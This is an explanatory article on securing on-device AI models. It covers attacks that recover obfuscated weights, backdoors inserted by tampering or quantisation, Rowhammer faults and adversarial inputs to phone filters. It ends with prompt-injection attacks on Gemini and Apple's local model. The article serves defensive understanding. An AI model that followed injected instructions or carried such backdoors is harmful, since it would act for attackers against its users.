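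Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling, so combining these operations repeatedly adds limited protection. Zhou and colleagues prove that any efficient combination reduces to the form (W + S + L)DΠ, where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. An attack that defeats this form therefore threatens every scheme built from these operations.

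Counting multiplications also leaves out the time spent moving data. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, one block of BERT, a small language model, took 923 milliseconds with a scheme called ArrowCloak. The accelerator's calculations took about 6 milliseconds of that, so a faster accelerator would hardly help. Transfers took 390 milliseconds and recovery took 461. A polished version should be much faster, because the prototype ran Python code in the secure area and passed data through sockets.

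### Matching columns by direction

A small example shows why weight disguises that take little computation leak information. A public model has two columns of weights, (3, 4) and (1, 0). The developer fine-tunes it on private data, and the columns become (3.1, 3.9) and (1.0, 0.1). The secure area then swaps the columns, doubles one and halves the other, so the accelerator sees (2.0, 0.2) and (1.55, 1.95).

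Anyone who knows the secret can easily recover the correct output. For the input (1, 2), the accelerator returns 2.4 and 5.45. The secure area halves the 2.4, doubles the 5.45 and swaps the results back to get 10.9 and 1.2, exactly what the fine-tuned weights would have given.

The attacker doesn't know the order or scaling of the columns, but can compare their directions. If each column is an arrow, scaling changes its length and swapping changes its position, but neither changes where it points. Fine-tuning usually changes the direction only a little. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, and is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

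| Exposed column | Similarity to public (3, 4) | Similarity to public (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.995 |
| (1.55, 1.95) | 0.9996 | 0.62 |

The right pairing is obvious, and the attacker can then estimate the scaling from the lengths. The public column (3, 4) has length 5 and its match has length 2.49, so the attacker multiplies the match by 2.01 and gets (3.11, 3.91). The other column becomes (0.995, 0.0995). Both results are much closer to the private weights than to the public ones, so the attacker has recovered most of what fine-tuning added. Real columns have hundreds or thousands of entries, which makes matching easier because two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

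### ArrowMatch, ArrowCloak and the low-rank break

An attack called ArrowMatch does this to real models protected by permutation and scaling. It pairs the columns by direction, then uses answers from the protected model to correct their lengths. *Game of Arrows* (2025) presented the attack along with a repair, ArrowCloak, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

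ArrowCloak changes the direction of each column of weights. The secure area creates one secret column v, scales each column of weights, adds a different multiple of v to each and shuffles the columns. To recover the answer, the secure area calculates Xv once and subtracts the right multiple of it from each result. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did little better than an attacker who had never seen the weights. Mao and colleagues report that inference with ArrowCloak takes roughly 1.5 times as long as with TSQP, which only scales the columns.

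Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026 by exploiting its use of the same v for every column. Suppose the private columns are (3.1, 3.9, 0) and (1.0, 0.1, 0), and v is (0, 0, 1). Adding 20v to the first and 35v to the second gives the exposed columns (3.1, 3.9, 20) and (1.0, 0.1, 35). These point in almost the same direction, so simple matching fails. But an attacker who notices the shared direction can ignore the third number and match the columns on the other two.

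Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds v in a real matrix even though v doesn't line up with a single coordinate, because v causes so much of the variation among the columns. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured the error, the estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. After removing that direction, the attack correctly paired 99.92% to 100% of the columns across six combinations of model and task. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT and needed only the disguised weights and the public model, with no queries or training data.

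ArrowCloak's designers had argued that undoing the disguise was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. Proving this would require showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem. The designers had also tested whether fine-tuning changes weights in the random-looking way their argument requires. All the protected layers of BERT passed those tests, but the attack still matched every column.

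An obvious fix is to use many shared directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so a copy that guessed at random would agree with it about half the time. They compared the extra arithmetic with the computation needed to do all the protected multiplications inside the secure area.

| Shared directions | Recovery arithmetic, as a share of the full multiplications | Columns matched | Copy agrees with the original |
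|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.1% |

The copy becomes useless only when recovery takes as much arithmetic as doing the multiplications inside the secure area, so using the accelerator no longer reduces the arithmetic done there.

### Collapse

Zhou and colleagues went further in September 2026 with Collapse, an attack on the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. Many schemes change their secret keys regularly, so the accelerator receives several disguised versions of the same weights. Collapse compares these versions to line up their columns, then uses four of the versions to separate the low-rank masks from what stays the same. It matches the remaining columns to the public model, corrects their lengths and briefly trains the result on labelled examples, up to 1% of the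 original training set.

Frequent key changes help the attacker. A disguise that takes little compute hides only part of a matrix, and each new key exposes a different part. The underlying weights stay the same, so the attacker can learn more about them by comparing the disguised versions.

The researchers tested the attack on four models, including two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on the same examples reached an average accuracy of 62.5%. The undisguised private weights averaged 91.1%. Collapse reached 90.0% to 90.6% against each of five published schemes and the general form. Copying the disguised weights without undoing the disguise gave only about 40%, so a developer who tested only that attack would think the schemes worked.

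Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns. In the two-column example, one exposed column might be (3.1, 3.9) + 2 × (1.0, 0.1) = (5.1, 4.1), which points in a different direction from either original. The scheme mixes rows in the same way. Each column or row combines with only one other, so recovery takes little computation. A BERT block took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

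Against the new scheme, Collapse averaged 62.2%, no better than an attacker without the weights. Some information may still have leaked. On a sentiment test with the smaller Qwen model, the attacker's copy scored 66.9%, against 51.2% for training the public model alone, although these were single runs and some of the gap may be chance. The average also includes tests where the copy did worse than the public model, and a real attacker would discard those copies. Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they say they don't claim universal security for it. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack it was designed to stop.

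### Protecting only the weights that matter

TensorShield returns to partial protection but chooses the weights more carefully. Sun and colleagues score each weight matrix by combining how much it contributed to training with how far fine-tuning shifted the parts of an image the model relies on. The system then simulates a thief who has the public model and under 1% of the data. It protects matrices one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, until the thief does at most about one percentage point better than against a fully hidden model.

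This gave almost the same measured protection as designs that hide everything and ran 5.85 times faster on average. Stolen copies were 28.54% less accurate on average than with designs that shield a fixed set of layers.

That result may overstate how well TensorShield protects a model, because Collapse can undo some disguises. TensorShield can run an important matrix either inside the secure area or, disguised, on the accelerator, depending on which is faster. Its simulated thief copies the exposed matrices but treats every protected one as hidden, including the disguised ones. If Collapse can undo TensorShield's disguise, those matrices are exposed too. A developer could avoid this risk by keeping all the important matrices inside the secure area. Sun and colleagues note that this is sometimes faster anyway, because phone graphics processors are fairly weak and disguising the weights takes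 extra work.

### Permutation locks and reused masks

TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights so that they give nonsense unless the input arrives in a matching order, and only the secure area holds that order. CoreGuard, from 2025, also protects the weights by permutation. Liu and colleagues include it among the lightweight schemes that an attacker can undo by comparing directions.

Another attack on these locks doesn't need a public model. In TransLinkGuard, the secure area receives values from the accelerator, adds a random mask, shuffles them and sends them back for the next multiplication. The mask stops an observer from working out the shuffle. After the multiplication, the secure area has to subtract the mask's effect, and calculating that effect for a fresh mask takes a full multiplication.

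*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) measured this overhead for Llama 3 8B on a server. With fresh masks, the model took 187 seconds to begin answering a 128-token prompt. The practical shortcut is to store a few masks with their effects already calculated and mix them in random proportions each time. With ten stored masks, the wait fell to 3.6 seconds and the memory per layer fell from 224 MB to 0.7 MB.

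The mixtures look random, but they all combine the same few stored masks. Suppose the secure area stores one mask, (1, 2, 1), and multiplies it by a new random number each time. An attacker who controls the accelerator sends in zeros and gets back (3, 6, 3), which reveals the pattern. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (5, 10, 6). That is five times the mask plus a 1 in the third position, so the shuffle moves the first number there. With ten stored masks, the attacker needs about a dozen samples to learn the pattern.

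In their own simulation of a TransLinkGuard-style system, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack works only if the system reuses masks and the attacker feeds false values into the secure area, whereas in Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak the attacker only observes.

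Reuse also weakens checks on the accelerator's work. Soter tries to catch an accelerator that returns false results by mixing test inputs, whose answers it already knows, with the real inputs. It builds every test from the same ten stored examples, and Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from the real inputs. A dishonest accelerator could therefore answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

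### Amulet's dense masks

Amulet, built by Mao and colleagues, mixes every row and column of each matrix with all the others, which should defeat matching by direction. This is practical because the masks cancel from one layer to the next, so the secure area only has to mask the input at the start and unmask the answer at the end. For a layer with weights W, the accelerator receives Q₁⁻¹WQ₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are secret random matrices. The input arrives already multiplied by Q₁, which the Q₁⁻¹ removes, and the result leaves multiplied by Q₂, which the next layer's weights remove. DynaMO's paired weights cancel in the same way, but use single numbers instead of matrices.

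The steps between the multiplications are harder, because some of them, such as setting negative numbers to zero, give the wrong result on mixed values. For these steps, Amulet temporarily replaces the mixing with a shuffle inside a larger matrix, which takes extra multiplications on the accelerator. On a laptop with an Nvidia graphics card, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as without protection. ResNet-50, an image classifier, grew from 90 to 266 MB. Amulet also needs fresh masks for each inference, which took 0.7 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. The researchers tested GPT-2 on classifying sentences, which takes one pass through the model, but writing a summary takes a pass for every fragment of text, so preparing masks could become a serious delay.

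Mao and colleagues prove that each disguised layer reveals no information about its weights, and argue that this remains true when the layers are combined. Their own formulas contradict the second claim. In the part of a language model that relates words to one another, Amulet releases two disguised matrices, N⁻¹WᵥS and S⁻¹WₒN. An attacker can multiply them, which cancels S and S⁻¹ and leaves N⁻¹(WᵥWₒ)N. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as WᵥWₒ and the same sum along its diagonal. The attacker therefore learns some exact facts about the private weights, and could use them to check which public model the developer started from.

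These facts are far from enough to rebuild the model, but they show that the proofs don't cover everything the attacker sees. The attack that broke ArrowCloak used the same kind of structure shared across released values. Mao and colleagues compared the statistics of the disguised and original weights, but they didn't try to extract a model protected by Amulet.

### How much depends on a public model?

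Liu and colleagues also tested the attack with the wrong starting model. They attacked a protected GPT-2 using an independently trained GPT-2 with the same architecture. The attack matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy scored 51.8% on a test where guessing gives about 50%. With the right public model, the attack matched every column and the copy scored 91.1%.

A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes it is therefore much safer from matching attacks, though not from the attack on reused masks. Few developers can afford to do that for a language model. Hiding which public model they started from helps little, because the attacker can try several and see which one matches. In Liu and colleagues' test, a score for how clearly the columns matched was 0.805 for the right model and 0.009 for the wrong one.

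A disguise is weakest when the developer uses a public model unchanged. KV-Shield, for example, tries to protect the user's data by shuffling some of the weights, which also shuffles the values the model caches while reading a message. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) points out that an attacker who knows an open model's original weights can also observe the shuffled ones as the accelerator loads them. By comparing the two, the attacker can work out the order of the shuffle and use it to recover the cached values.

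Stronger masking exists for data centres but needs far more hardware. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a system called MOSAIC needs about 290 GB for its masked weights and uses one trusted graphics processor and three untrusted ones. The Maverick system needs one of each, but a phone has no trusted graphics processor.

A developer who has fine-tuned a public model should assume that a determined device owner can undo any of the low-overhead methods of disguising the weights. If the model or its private part is small enough, it can run entirely inside the secure area. For a larger model, extending the protection to the accelerator is safer and faster. Nvidia's Hopper data-centre chips already offer this, with less than 7% overhead for most language model requests, according to *From Models to Services*. On phones, this protection depends on manufacturers adopting designs such as TZ-LLM or ASGARD.

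## How is a model kept from being altered?

An attacker can replace a model's whole file, or change the code that prepares its input, without reading the original weights, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent tampering. Owners who alter a model on their own phones mostly affect themselves. The greater danger is an altered model reaching other people's phones, which could happen through a doctored app, a careless supplier or malware with root access.

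A model can change at five points, and each needs its own check.

| When the model changes | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | A supplier provides a model with a backdoor | Provenance records, and tests of the exact file that will ship |
| In delivery | Someone repackages the app or swaps a download | Signature and version number, checked before installation |
| In storage | Malware with root access rewrites the weight file | Hash, compared whenever the phone loads the model |
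| In memory | Malware or a hardware fault changes the loaded weights | A secure area, or repeated checks while the model runs |
| In retraining on the device | False data steers a personalised model | Tests of the new weights, and a fresh hash from the secure area |

### From the signature to the loaded model

Secure boot verifies the operating system, the operating system verifies the app, and the app or the operating system verifies the model. For the last step, the developer signs a manifest that contains a version number and a hash of every file that affects the result, including the weights, the vocabulary and the preprocessing settings. If an attacker changes one weight, the file no longer matches its hash, and the attacker can't sign a new manifest without the developer's private key.

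The public key used to check the model also needs protection. An attacker who can rewrite the app could replace that key with their own, so the key should be stored in software that an earlier link in the chain has already verified.

A check at installation doesn't protect the file afterwards, so the phone should repeat it whenever it loads the model. At 1 GB a second, hashing a 1.5 GB language model takes 1.5 seconds. A hash tree spreads out this work. The developer divides the file into about 366,000 blocks of 4 KB and hashes each one, then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating this until a single hash remains. The phone can then check each block when reading it, with at most four hash calculations. Android checks its own system files this way.

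A hash tree can't detect changes made after the weights reach memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper, lists such changes among the main threats, along with theft of the signing key. A thief could use that key to sign an altered model, so the developer needs a way to revoke the key on users' phones.

Delivering the model straight to a secure area removes some of these risks. In the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, the secure area can periodically request updates from the provider. The main operating system still carries the encrypted traffic, so it could block an update, but it couldn't substitute another model unnoticed.

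### Old versions with valid signatures

A model's signature stays valid after the developer finds a flaw in the model. Suppose version 5 contains a backdoor and version 6 removes it. If an attacker reinstalls version 5, it still passes every signature and hash check.

Rollback protection prevents an older version of the model from being installed by storing the lowest version number the phone will accept. Once version 6 has installed and started properly, the phone raises that number from 5 to 6. Raising it earlier could leave the phone without a working model if version 6 failed to start.

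The version number must be stored where an attacker can't reset it. If it were kept in an ordinary file, malware with root access could restore the old number along with the old model. Secure hardware can provide a counter that only goes up, and the secure area can use one counter to protect a list of minimum versions for many models.

Rollback protection can't help a phone that never receives version 6. The renewable key leases that Microsoft recommends cover that case, because the server can stop renewing the key for version 5.

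### What a signature leaves open

A signature proves where a model came from, but not that it behaves well. If a developer unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, every later check will protect the backdoor from alteration along with the rest of the model.

Poisoned training data is one source of such backdoors, and quantisation can activate another kind. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues in which the backdoor stays dormant until a standard tool converts the full-precision model's weights to 8-bit whole numbers. The attack exploits the small errors this conversion introduces.

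Suppose a trigger affects the model's score through three weights, 1.4, 1.4 and −2.8. They add up to zero, so the trigger does nothing. If quantisation rounds them to whole numbers, they become 1, 1 and −3, which add up to −1, and the trigger now lowers the score. A developer who tests only the full-precision model won't see this. The developer has to test the quantised file, and should sign it only after it passes.

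Another approach, called property attestation, is to attest a model's properties as well as its identity. *PAL\*M* (2026) applies this to large generative models. Earlier property attestation systems could produce signed evidence about a model's training data and process. Such evidence would make it harder for a supplier to lie about a model's origins or test results. But a model can pass an honest test and still have a backdoor, because the testers don't know which trigger to try.

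### Doctored apps

*DeepPayload* (2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. The attack turns the compiled model back into a graph of operations, then adds a small network that detects the trigger and a branch that selects the answer. When the trigger is absent, the branch returns the original model's answer, so the app seems to work normally.

The researchers tested the attack on five models with samples collected from 30 users. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it detected the trigger up to 93.5% of the time, and that 54 of the 116 Android apps studied were vulnerable, including some that were popular or had security functions. Later attacks are harder to spot by inspecting the model. Huang and colleagues describe one that hides its payload among the weights and another that leaves the model's structure unchanged. A hash check would catch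 any of these attacks if it happened after signing, because each one changes the file.

A hash of the model file doesn't detect changes to the code around it. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered the code that prepares images for a model. They found 517 Google Play apps that used Google's TensorFlow Lite format, of which 320 used ML Kit, a Google toolkit with ready-made models. They inserted their code into 261 of those (81.56%).

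That figure, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues list as the attack's success rate, counts only insertions. Sang and colleagues illustrated the effect on results with only two apps, in which changing the value that records an image's rotation stopped face detection and selfie segmentation from working. In a separate test with Google's sample code, changing the image size affected how long face detection took.

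The attack also requires people to install the doctored app, for example from an unofficial store. Android won't accept it as an update to the genuine app, because the attacker can't sign it with the developer's key. For new installations, the developer's server can use attestation to check which key signed the app before sending it anything valuable. An app that works entirely offline has no server to make this check.

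### Sixteen bytes in an Apple model

An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, which rebuilds a read-only phone model in an editable form and calculates new values for selected weights without training. The edited model can be less accurate or contain a backdoor, yet still answer ordinary inputs well. The hard part is finding, among millions of weights, the few that control a behaviour.

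An attacker has little to search in a tiny model. In their study of Apple's models, Agyemang and colleagues edited one with a 208-byte weight file. It predicts whether to group a set of events or show the most recent one. The researchers replaced four weights, 16 bytes in all, with extreme values. For seven of eight test inputs, the prediction switched from grouping the events to showing the most recent one, with a reported probability of 100%. The eighth became a 50/50 tie.

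The researchers also reversed the signs of the weights in 64 bytes of a second model, which predicts whether someone will engage with a widget. Every test prediction changed from "not engaged" to "engaged". The device loaded both altered files, and the researchers found no hash or signature check on the weights in the code they inspected.

Apple instead puts a cryptographic seal on the whole system volume, and the device verifies the seal when it starts. For the test, the researchers jailbroke a virtual device running iOS 26.1, which removed Apple's restrictions, and then suspended the seal. This made the system files writable until the next restart. Restarting the device restored the original predictions.

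This edit poses little risk to an ordinary iPhone user. According to Agyemang and colleagues, even an attacker with root access to a standard iPhone could not make the sealed volume writable without a jailbreak or control of the boot process. They argue that an attacker who controlled the boot process could make the changes survive a restart, but they didn't demonstrate it. Someone with that much control could read the user's messages directly and would gain little by altering a suggestion. The researchers also queried the models directly and did not observe any iOS feature acting on the false predictions.

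The result matters more for people who jailbreak their phones, because they may have no other check once the seal is off. Agyemang and colleagues edited only models on the sealed volume, so their test doesn't show how well iOS protects the models that Apple delivers as separate downloads. The phone stores some of these outside the sealed volume, where an attacker with root access may be able to modify them.

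According to the paper, hashing each file when it loads would have caught every edit with little delay. Its timings support this. Two of Apple's message filters took more than 300 milliseconds to load for the first time, while hashing a 1.5 MB filter at 1 GB a second would take 1.5 milliseconds.

### Weights that are supposed to change

Some models learn from their user, so their weights change legitimately. Agyemang and colleagues found 11 copies of three Apple models marked as retrainable on the device, including the two they had edited. They point out that personalisation and tampering look the same in the file. The developer can't sign the new weights in advance, because they don't exist until the phone has trained them.

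A safer design keeps the signed model unchanged and stores what the phone learns in a separate file. After training, the secure area computes an authentication code for that file, using a key that never leaves the device. It does this only for the approved training program, so malware that rewrites the file can't produce a matching code. Before using the new weights, the phone can test them on a fixed set of examples and reject any that do much worse than the original. If problems appear later, deleting the separate file returns the phone to the signed model.

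These checks confirm which program wrote the weights. Someone who can feed that program false training examples can still steer the model's behavior, so the developer should also limit how much each round of training can change the weights.

### Bits that flip in memory

Weights can change in memory even if no program writes to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that nearby cells lose charge and their bits flip. This lets the program change data it has no permission to access.

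Flipping a single bit can severely damage a quantised model, because the model keeps a few values at higher precision, such as the biases that a layer adds to its results. One flip can change an 8-bit whole number by at most 128 steps, which made quantised models appear resistant, but it can change a 32-bit whole number by more than two billion. The 32-bit steps may be smaller, but the effect is still severe. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single random bits in ResNet18, an image classifier. A flip in a high-precision value typically reduced accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit weight typically had no effect on accuracy.

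The CoarseHammer attack targets a model's high-precision values. Earlier attacks generally had to flip exact bits, and most required knowledge of the weights. CoarseHammer requires knowledge of only the model's architecture, and it can use any bit flip within the targeted values. The researchers ran it on an Intel server with DDR4 memory that had built-in Rowhammer protection. After preparation, the attack took 24 to 32 seconds. It brought the median accuracy of all ten models, including four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

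CoarseHammer ruins a model but doesn't let the attacker control what the model does. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes using memory faults to insert a backdoor into a running model. This is harder across many devices, because each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells, so one set of target bits won't work on all of them.

The evidence for phones is older. *TRRespass* (2020) flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones, but it didn't attack AI models. According to the paper, two phones of the same model can contain memory from different manufacturers, so a result from one may not apply to the other. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that LPDDR4, a common type of phone memory at the time, often had two or three flips close together, which is more than its built-in error correction can repair.

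Rowhammer attacks still work on computers with newer memory protections. *Phoenix* flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested. *GPUThor* (2026) attacks graphics cards that have error-correcting memory, and The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that it led to root access on the computer. Someone who runs local AI on a shared workstation therefore has more reason to worry than a phone owner. CoarseHammer would also need changes to work on a phone. For example, it times its steps by reading another program's memory statistics, which Android hides from ordinary apps.

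Two existing defences did little against CoarseHammer. Limiting the range of the model's intermediate values left the attack's success rate unchanged. Returning answers from randomly chosen points in the network only raised the median number of flips needed to ruin ResNet18 from four to six.

Protecting the vulnerable values may work better. *DeepHammer* (2020) suggested keeping the most sensitive layers in the processor's cache, where faults in main memory would not affect them. In the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the high-precision values made up less than 0.04% of the stored bits. For a model with three billion 8-bit weights, that is about 1.2 MB, which a phone could hash again in roughly a millisecond. An attacker would then have to target the 8-bit weights, where random bit flips seldom do much damage.

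### Checking a model while it runs

A secure area can also inspect a model that runs outside it. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a timer inside the secure area regularly triggers a check of a few layers while a language model writes its answer. If a check fails, the device resets. The developer can set how often the checks run, depending on how much delay users will accept.

Checking a few layers at a time works because the chance of missing a change shrinks with each round. Suppose an attacker has altered one of 32 layers, and each round checks two at random. The chance of missing the change is 30/32, or about 94%, in one round, but the chance of missing it in every round falls to about 4% after 50 rounds and about 0.2% after 100. However, the model may produce many false answers before a check detects the change.

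AttestLLM checks the model's layers for a watermark to confirm that the device is running an authorised model. A watermark has to survive small changes to the weights, so a small malicious edit might leave it intact. An exact hash of the weights would detect the edit, unless the attacker restored the original weights just before each check.

### Smaller devices

Sensors, wearables and other devices with microcontrollers have too little memory and computing power for many of these defences. A 2024 survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues judged obfuscation and standard encrypted connections impractical for these devices, but found secure boot and hardware locks on memory still feasible.

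Ordinary attestation shows what software such a device has installed, but not which model produced a particular answer. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) adds a separate proof of which model did. Someone who wants a trustworthy answer sends the device a random number. The device reads its own sensor and runs the model, while its secure area keeps other software away from the code and weights. The secure area then produces a proof that links the random number, the code, the model and the answer. A result from a different model, a different device or an interrupted run will fail the check. The person checking never needs to see the sensor data, which may be private.

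On a small development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The inference code stays outside the secure area, so a flaw in it can't expose the device's other secrets, though it could still produce a false answer. The design by Kiri and colleagues also does not cover physical attacks or deliberately induced hardware faults.

Malware on a network of small devices may change their software between checks. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) presents a protocol that resists this and checks all the devices at the same time. To save power, each device authenticates a short, fixed-length record. A prototype runs on the MSP430, a low-power microcontroller.

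Memory watchpoints, a debugging feature, give more immediate warning by interrupting the processor when a program accesses a chosen address. *WATSON* (2026) uses them to guard a copy of the addresses that tell a program where to continue after each function. This protects the program's flow and doesn't cover model weights, but a developer could also use watchpoints to guard a few critical weights. Microcontrollers usually have only a handful of watchpoints. Watchpoints also respond only to a program's memory accesses, so they would miss a bit that flips because its memory cell has lost charge.

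*Michscan* (2025) checks for changes to a model by measuring how much power its microcontroller draws. Before deployment, the user records a template of the power drawn while the genuine model runs. Later measurements that differ from this template suggest that someone has altered the model. The user doesn't need to see the weights or get help from the developer, but does need measuring equipment and a new template after every legitimate update.

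## How is inference protected against hostile inputs?

An attacker who can't alter a model may still control its inputs. A correctly signed model can misclassify a subtly altered photograph or follow instructions hidden in a text message. Some defences try to make the model harder to fool, while others limit the harm when it is fooled. The second kind works better against an attacker who knows how the defences work.

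### How a small change flips an answer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a filter takes four brightness values from a photo, each between 0 and 1, multiplies them by the weights 2, −3, 1 and −2, and adds the results. It hides the photo if the total is above zero. For the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the filter hides the photo.

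An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each value with a negative weight by 0.02. The total falls by 0.02 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.16, to −0.06, and the filter lets the photo through. Few people would notice such a small change in brightness.

Large images make the attack easier because they have more values to change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. When the attacker changes each value slightly so that every change pushes the total the same way, the tiny effects add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about equally large, the attacker's changes typically move the total about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as random ones.

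In a neural network, the best direction for each change depends on the input. The attacker finds that direction by computing a gradient, as in training, but changes the input instead of the weights.

### What a local copy gives the attacker

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from server queries, and can test any number of altered inputs offline without being noticed.

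Model formats for phones usually leave out gradient calculations, because apps need only the model's outputs. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool, REOM, that restores them. REOM could handle 226 of 244 models from Android apps, compared with 16 for existing conversion tools.

The researchers then attacked nine image classifiers with REOM and, for comparison, with the older method of designing the altered images on a similar public model. In their best-known result, REOM succeeded 89.03% of the time and the older method 10.23%. Both figures come from a single model that recognises everyday objects, and REOM's changes to the images were only a hundredth as large as the older method's. With changes that small, REOM's success rate on the other eight models ranged from under 1% to about 73%. When both methods made the larger changes,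 REOM fooled the nine models 96% to 100% of the time, and the older method 2% to 41%.

In practice, the attacker also has to get the altered image to someone else's model. A messaging app can do that for them.

### The photo filter on Android phones

SafetyCore, which Google introduced in November 2024, lets other Android apps check images for sensitive content. Google Messages uses it to blur nude pictures and warn the recipient. The check runs on the phone, so Google doesn't receive the picture.

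In September 2025, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine described in *Breaking SafetyCore* how they extracted the model from a Pixel 6, which stored it without encryption. They used REOM to restore the gradients. Quantisation didn't stop them, because the file also contained the scaling factors needed to approximate the original weights. They altered three harmless pictures so that Google Messages blurred them and showed a warning. They say the same method can make the filter miss explicit pictures, but they chose not to show this for ethical reasons.

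Failing to detect a nude picture is the more serious failure. People who send unwanted nude pictures have a reason to defeat the filter, and they control its input. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices use the same model, so a picture that gets past the filter on the sender's phone should also get past it on the recipient's.

The researchers say their attack can bypass the filter completely, but they give no success rate and tested only one version of the model. They work for Skyld AI, which sells model protection. Their attempt to reconstruct training images from the model failed, possibly because the pictures in each category varied so much.

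### Invisible characters in text messages

Agyemang and colleagues tested the filters that Apple's software uses to label text messages as promotional or transactional. They inserted characters that take up no space on the screen, so a message looked the same to a person but gave the model different input. This changed the Indian English filter's label for 13 of 20 messages and the US English filter's label for 14 of 20.

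These samples are small. Even if the 20 messages were a random selection, a result of 13 would be consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. The US figure is even less certain, because the researchers couldn't find the software that converts text into numbers for that model and built a substitute. They treat its 70% as an approximate upper bound. They also recorded only the filters' labels, not whether messages reached the inbox.

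Scammers may not need the invisible characters, because the filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered, hand-written phishing messages as transactional. A second Apple filter sorts transactional messages into types, but it takes the same text as input and has the same weakness. Of the seven messages with invisible characters that did not fool the first Indian English filter, five changed the second filter's label.

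### Making a classifier harder to fool

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, correctly labeled, to the training data. For the four-value filter, it might change the weights to 1, −1, 1 and −1. The original photo would then score 0.4, and an attacker would have to change every value by more than 0.1 to get it through, compared with 0.0125 before. This protection doesn't depend on keeping the new weights secret.

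Adversarial training prepares a model only for the kinds of change it includes, and an attacker can still make a larger change. Teaching the model to recognise one particular altered picture achieves little, because an attacker can generate countless variants. Guyomard and colleagues also note that adversarial training often makes a model perform worse.

Randomisation, such as resizing each image by a random amount, makes the model's answers less predictable but does little against an attacker who has a copy of the model. If the four-value filter added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to its total, the altered photo, whose total is −0.06, would still get through every time. For a larger model, an attacker can repeat the random step thousands of times and keep only the alterations that nearly always work. JPEG compression removes part of an alteration, but an attacker can include compression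 in the same tests.

Removing invisible characters is a better defence because the model then receives the original text, whatever the attacker knows. Agyemang and colleagues recommend it but haven't tested it. An app can't delete these characters in every language, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them in ordinary spelling. Lookalike letters from other alphabets need a separate detector. In another test, the researchers replaced every Latin letter that had a Cyrillic lookalike, which changed half of the Indian English filter's labels.

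### Instructions hidden in a message

A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as one sequence of text. Prompt injection works because nothing in that sequence reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from the text it should only read. An attacker can only falsify the summary if the model can do nothing but summarize, for example by inserting a fraudulent phone number, but may be able to make a model with access to tools send messages, change appointments or pay bills.

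*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that hidden instructions in notifications could take over Google's Gemini assistant on Android. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes an attack on the local language model in Apple's operating systems. The attack got past Apple's filters and produced the attacker's chosen output 76% of the time over 100 prompts. It worked even though, as far as RSAC could tell, apps can't read the model's weights.

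AppleInsider notes that third-party apps can use Apple's model. RSAC warns that an attacker could therefore reach any data those apps can reach, though its test measured only the model's output. RSAC reported the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC has seen no sign that criminals used the attack.

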